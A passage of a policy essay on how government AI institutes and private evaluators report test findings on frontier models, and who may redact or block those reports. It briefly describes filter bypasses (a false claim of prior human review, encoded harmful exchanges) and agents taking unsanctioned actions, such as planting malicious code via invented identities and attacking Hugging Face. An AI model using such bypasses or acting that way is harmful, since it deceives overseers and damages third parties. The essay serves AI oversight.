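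Anthropic described a similar process. Government testers found, for example, that they could get past one of its filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form, and the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking it. An automated system produced a third attack by improving weaker ones step by step. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

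These accounts are good evidence that showing developers the findings early can make products safer, but weaker evidence about the flaws that remained. OpenAI did not say how many of AISI's reports led to no change, and neither company described a dispute with the testers about how serious a flaw was. A company can choose to report only its successes, while a government report on the same work might include the failures.

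The governments have mostly left public accounts of this work to the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that praises the access the institute received and refers readers to the companies' websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. Neither post contradicts the companies or confirms particular repairs. Security is a reason to keep the details short, because a full description of a jailbreak could help people develop another. But the institutes could still have published how many serious flaws they had found and how many were still open.

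### Two accounts of Mythos 5

In 2026, readers could compare a government's account of an Anthropic model with the company's own. AISI's incident report on its July cyber tests attributed 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a human rejected the code.

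Anthropic did not dispute the basic account and acknowledged in August that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. A later company assessment found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with its successor, Mythos 5.1. AISI had seen unsanctioned actions in 21% of its Mythos 5 runs, a lower rate than Anthropic's, but the two tests were too different to compare directly. Anthropic also cautioned that its simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour.

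The accounts differ more in what outsiders can check. AISI ran the July tests in its own environment and kept the transcripts, so it could publish counts for each model. The government has not checked Anthropic's improvement from 80% to 30% in this way, because AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had not finished its separate review of AISI's transcripts by 10 September.

OpenAI published the system card for its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and AISI published its Zero Energy results in December. A developer can therefore publish its own account of a model at least two weeks before the government does, even if it requests no changes to the government's report.

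### What is public about the agreements

Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published a testing agreement with a developer. The announcements about CAISI's agreements focus on changes to the product. According to NIST, the US institute planned in 2024 to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST's May 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to fix. Neither passage covers who may comment on a report, redact it or block it.

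The type of contract could affect whether test results become public. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between US federal laboratories and outside partners. Federal law lets an agency withhold some commercially sensitive results of such research from public-records requests for up to five years. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's agreements with AI developers are of the same type. If they are, CAISI could withhold some test results from the public even if the developer did not veto their release.

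In February 2024, AISI set out a general policy of keeping the details of its methods confidential and publishing selected results without proprietary or sensitive information. This gives developers' secrets some protection, but the policy does not specify who decides what counts as proprietary if AISI and a developer disagree.

The White House has also kept the text of its testing framework secret. The office of the national cyber director told the nonprofit Protect Democracy on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The office withheld these messages partly on the grounds that the partners'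 names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The refusal to disclose customer lists is understandable because they are ordinary commercial secrets, but that is a poor reason to withhold any general terms the framework may have for handling findings. Outsiders don't know whether a developer may comment on a draft, how long it has to do so, who settles disputes over redactions, or whether any company can block publication.

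### The dispute over private evaluators' right to publish

More is known about the terms for private evaluators because some of their negotiations leaked. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rival developers.

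Reuters also saw a contract with language that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in a report without the company's consent. The strictness of this limit depends on what counts as "confidential". An evaluator can still publish most conclusions if the term covers only source code and training methods, but the company can veto nearly the whole report if it covers everything the evaluator learned through its access. A single contract can't show how common the clause is.

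Anthropic replied that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

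The replies do not refute everything in the report. Anthropic in effect acknowledged that a right to approve a new evaluator's report is a power to block it. OpenAI's reply rules out a veto over the whole text but not large redactions.

Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are much better. The company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Anthropic may want to see careful work first, but the prospect of better terms also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

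Private evaluators had already published criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, explained the differences and advised readers to use the original (METR (2026)). For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR read the unredacted report and told readers about the redactions in the public version. Readers could therefore see some of the effect of Anthropic's own review, which the 2024 government summaries did not show.

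Formal rights don't remove all of the pressure. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

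That admission may be more relevant to governments than the contract clause, because an evaluator with full legal freedom to publish can still soften a report in order to be invited back.

### How far the dispute bears on governments

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has sought the same control over reports by CAISI or AISI. Their main argument for that control is also weaker for government reports, because officials don't work for rival companies and US law already punishes them for leaking trade secrets. A company that trusts a government with an unreleased model shouldn't also need to approve the government's conclusions.

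Government testers would face the same choice between giving a useful explanation and protecting a company's secrets. A person with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be necessary for judging risk. For example, a report might explain that a model hides its mistakes because of how the company rewarded it in training. That would help readers judge whether the next model will do the same, but it would also help a competitor learn how the company trains its models.

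Governments also have secrets of their own and may not want to publish at all. In June, the White House reportedly instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If a report on an American model doesn't appear, outsiders can't tell whether the developer objected, an official did, or both did. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), accepts that disclosure will vary with an evaluator's position and interests but argues that some principles should apply to all evaluators, including government agencies. A reasonable first principle would be to disclose who had the power to change or stop a report.

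### How other inspectors handle objections

Auditors and regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In the examples below, those being inspected can see and respond to findings but cannot prevent the inspector from reaching a conclusion.

| | Early sight | Reply | Confidential matter | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits | A draft report, usually for no more than 30 days | Written comments, which GAO normally prints | Restricted details left out of the public version | None |
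| US drug-plant inspections | A list of observations at the end of the visit | A written response, usually within 15 business days | Trade secrets redacted | None |
| Fines under the EU AI Act | The Commission's preliminary findings | A right to be heard before the decision | Legal protection for trade secrets | None, though a court can overturn the decision |

GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. It sends an agency a draft, prints the agency's letter in an appendix, and explains where it agrees or disagrees. By law, an agency can't delay the report by missing the comment deadline, and the final version must explain any significant changes GAO made in response to comments. When GAO publishes a version of a restricted report, it tells readers that it has left out sensitive information. A government AI tester could adopt most of these practices without new legislation.

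The comparison with GAO is imperfect. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, so an agency angered by one audit can't refuse the next. A model's weaknesses can also be more dangerous to publish than most problems in a government programme, and printing a company's letter could reveal something the testers had removed.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison to AI testing in one respect, because it inspects private companies with valuable secrets. When its inspectors find possible violations in a drug plant, they give the managers a written list before leaving. The company can dispute an item or describe its corrections. If it replies within 15 business days, the agency generally considers the response before deciding whether to send a warning letter, which it publishes with redactions. The response doesn't erase the inspectors' original observations.

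The FDA's experience also suggests some caution about company accounts of government findings. For years the agency kept secret most of the letters in which it declined to approve a new drug, so investors and patients relied on companies' announcements. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the announcements and found that the companies had mentioned only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one company's announcement included that fact. AI companies may be more open, as the ChatGPT Agent example suggests, but outsiders cannot make the same comparison while the governments' findings stay private.

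The EU's right to be heard protects companies from punishment, so the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it. For other measures, a provider normally gets at least 10 working days to reply, except in urgent cases. That is a long time in a 30-day pre-release test. But CAISI and AISI can't fine anyone, so they don't need such a formal procedure. Giving the company five working days to correct facts and mark secrets seems fair for most reports, with a longer delay only for a flaw it is actively repairing.

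### How hosting affects bargaining over a report

The side that holds the evidence can argue more forcefully over a draft. Evaluators who work at a developer's offices are in the weakest position, because their notes and the underlying records may be on company machines. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised OpenAI's cooperation, but a less determined team might have published from the incomplete set.

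Government testers with query access can save every prompt and reply, so the developer can't deny what the model wrote. But the developer may hold the only record of why the model wrote it. Suppose testers report that a model failed a task, and the developer answers that a filter blocked one step by mistake. The testers can publish the result, but they can't settle the disagreement without the filter's logs, which are on the developer's servers. They could avoid some of these disputes by requiring the developer to preserve the relevant logs and supply them before it comments on the draft.

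When a model is tested in an enclave, the government and the developer do much of their bargaining before the test, when they agree on who receives the results. If the developer gets the right to see the results first, a right to publish them later may not remove that advantage.

A government with its own copy of a model can repeat a disputed test in front of a sceptic and keep all the records. CAISI and AISI can do this with open-weight models. They jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed leading US models in cyber capabilities, according to an AISI summary. They didn't need the developer's cooperation to obtain the model, and the developer couldn't threaten to withdraw it.

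Officials who hold the records for a closed model may still not be free to publish them. The agreement might require the developer's consent, and classification or trade-secret law might forbid publication. US agencies generally have to warn a company before they release its confidential business information in response to a public-records request, and the company can sue to block the release. In Britain, a developer could sue for breach of contract or confidence, though judges can allow disclosure in the public interest. To be able to publish over a developer's objection, a government therefore needs an agreement that gives it that right and defines confidential information narrowly.

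Even a government with a clear right to publish has to consider whether a report could affect its access to the next model. AISI's report on Mythos 5 appeared only weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The reported White House request to hold models back from AISI is a more likely explanation than retaliation, and there is no evidence that the report played a part. Given the timing, a tester in AISI's position might still wonder whether it did. Developers could reduce that worry by promising access to a fixed number of future models, whatever the reports on earlier ones conclude.
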